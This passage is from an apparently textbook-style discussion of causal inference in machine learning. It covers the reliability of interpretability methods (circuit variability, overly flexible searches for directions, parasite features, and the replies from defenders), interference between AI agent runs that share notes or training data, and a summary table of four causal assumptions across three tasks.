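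*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from the same model can have little in common when researchers draw a new sample of inputs. Some of this variation is due to chance, which more data could reduce, so it does not prove that the model has several equally good circuits. Circuits that look different might also do the same thing, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits that resulted from different defensible choices of method and found that they were not interchangeable.

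### How flexible the search can be

A search for directions can succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it if they allow arbitrarily complicated combinations of activations. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. With a sufficiently flexible search, researchers can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the answer the algorithm requires, and find activations that produce it.

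Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to a shop, and Ben gave a drink to ...". The hypothetical algorithm finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one. With a flexible search, the researchers reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had not learned anything.

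Limiting the search to linear combinations (weighted sums) avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information in that form, and it doesn't exclude every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1). The unit has no connections to later layers, so it can't affect anything the model does. Suppose that another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, with negative values for singular, and that its value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman".

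| | Gender unit | Verb direction | Sum | Verb minus gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Replacing the sum but not the difference moves the verb direction to +0.5, so the model continues "the man" with a plural verb. The test seems to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model contains no such rule. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

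They found such features in real language models, including one for the carry in addition. Replacing it changed the tens digit as the schoolbook method predicts. But when they deleted the two directions the search had found, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The model apparently doesn't need these directions to add, though this isn't quite proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

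### The defenders' replies

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a similar illusion, in which a replacement works by activating a normally dormant pathway. They concluded that the method needs additional evidence, not that it is unfit for interpretability. Wu and others replied that a direction can be a real part of the mechanism even if part of it has no effect on later layers, because a network need not store information in exactly the form that later layers use. They added that the explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling the model.

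The first point is a good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it has no effect. It supports the carry feature less well, because the whole pair of directions was almost unnecessary there. A developer who wants to know what a model does when nobody intervenes also needs more than prediction and control.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They note that philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when critics argued that a loose enough mapping makes the idea of carrying out a computation trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept that looser mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They think the best way to explore such questions is to ask how well an explanation generalizes and predicts.

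Some of the critics' own evidence supports this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their flexible search had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. A researcher should therefore keep some names, numbers or sentence types out of the search and test the explanation on those. A useful second test is to delete the direction and measure how much the model's normal performance drops. An explanation that passes both tests may still not be the only one.

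### When one run affects another

The no-interference assumption is easy to satisfy for a network with fixed weights that processes each input separately, because one run doesn't affect the next. It can fail when runs share a context, a memory or later training.

Runs share a context when a researcher puts ten answers into one prompt and asks a language model to score them all. The score of the fifth answer can then depend on the first four. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt prevents this. If that is too expensive, the researcher can randomize the order, which averages the score over the possible neighbours but does not remove their influence.

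AI agents often keep notes that later runs can read. Suppose a company tests whether telling an agent to check its code before submitting it improves the results. The agent succeeds 60% of the time without the instruction and 80% of the time with it. But all runs share one file of notes, and the runs with the instruction write down that checking helps. If half of the runs without the instruction read this and start checking too, that group's success rate rises to 70%, and the test shows a gain of 10 points instead of 20.

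Giving each run its own copy of the notes would fix the test. But if the agents will share notes in normal use, the company needs to know the effect on a whole group of runs. It can measure that effect by randomizing groups of runs, with one shared file per group, as with the towns in the marketplace example.

Later training can connect runs that were separate. If a developer trains the next version of a model on transcripts from both arms of an experiment that is still running, the treatment in one arm can affect outcomes in the other, as happens when a recommender retrains on shared data. The developer can freeze the model until the experiment ends or train a separate copy on each arm's transcripts.

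### The three tasks and the four assumptions

| Assumption | Effect of a text attribute | Preferences from logged choices | Replaced activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorability | Secured by design for who reads which text, open for other attributes that differ between the texts | Open, unless developers assign prompts and answers at random | Secured by design, because the researcher chooses the replacements |
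| Consistency | Open, though reading samples of the rewrites helps | Partly checkable, by comparing choices when the answers swap places | Open, because several descriptions can fit the same replacement |
| No interference | Secured by design for a fixed reward model that scores texts separately, checkable for people | Checkable, by showing the same pair early and late in different raters' sessions | Secured by design with fixed weights and separate contexts |
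| Overlap | Checkable for attributes that someone has measured | Checkable for recorded features, open for the rest | Partly checkable, by comparing replaced activations with natural ones |
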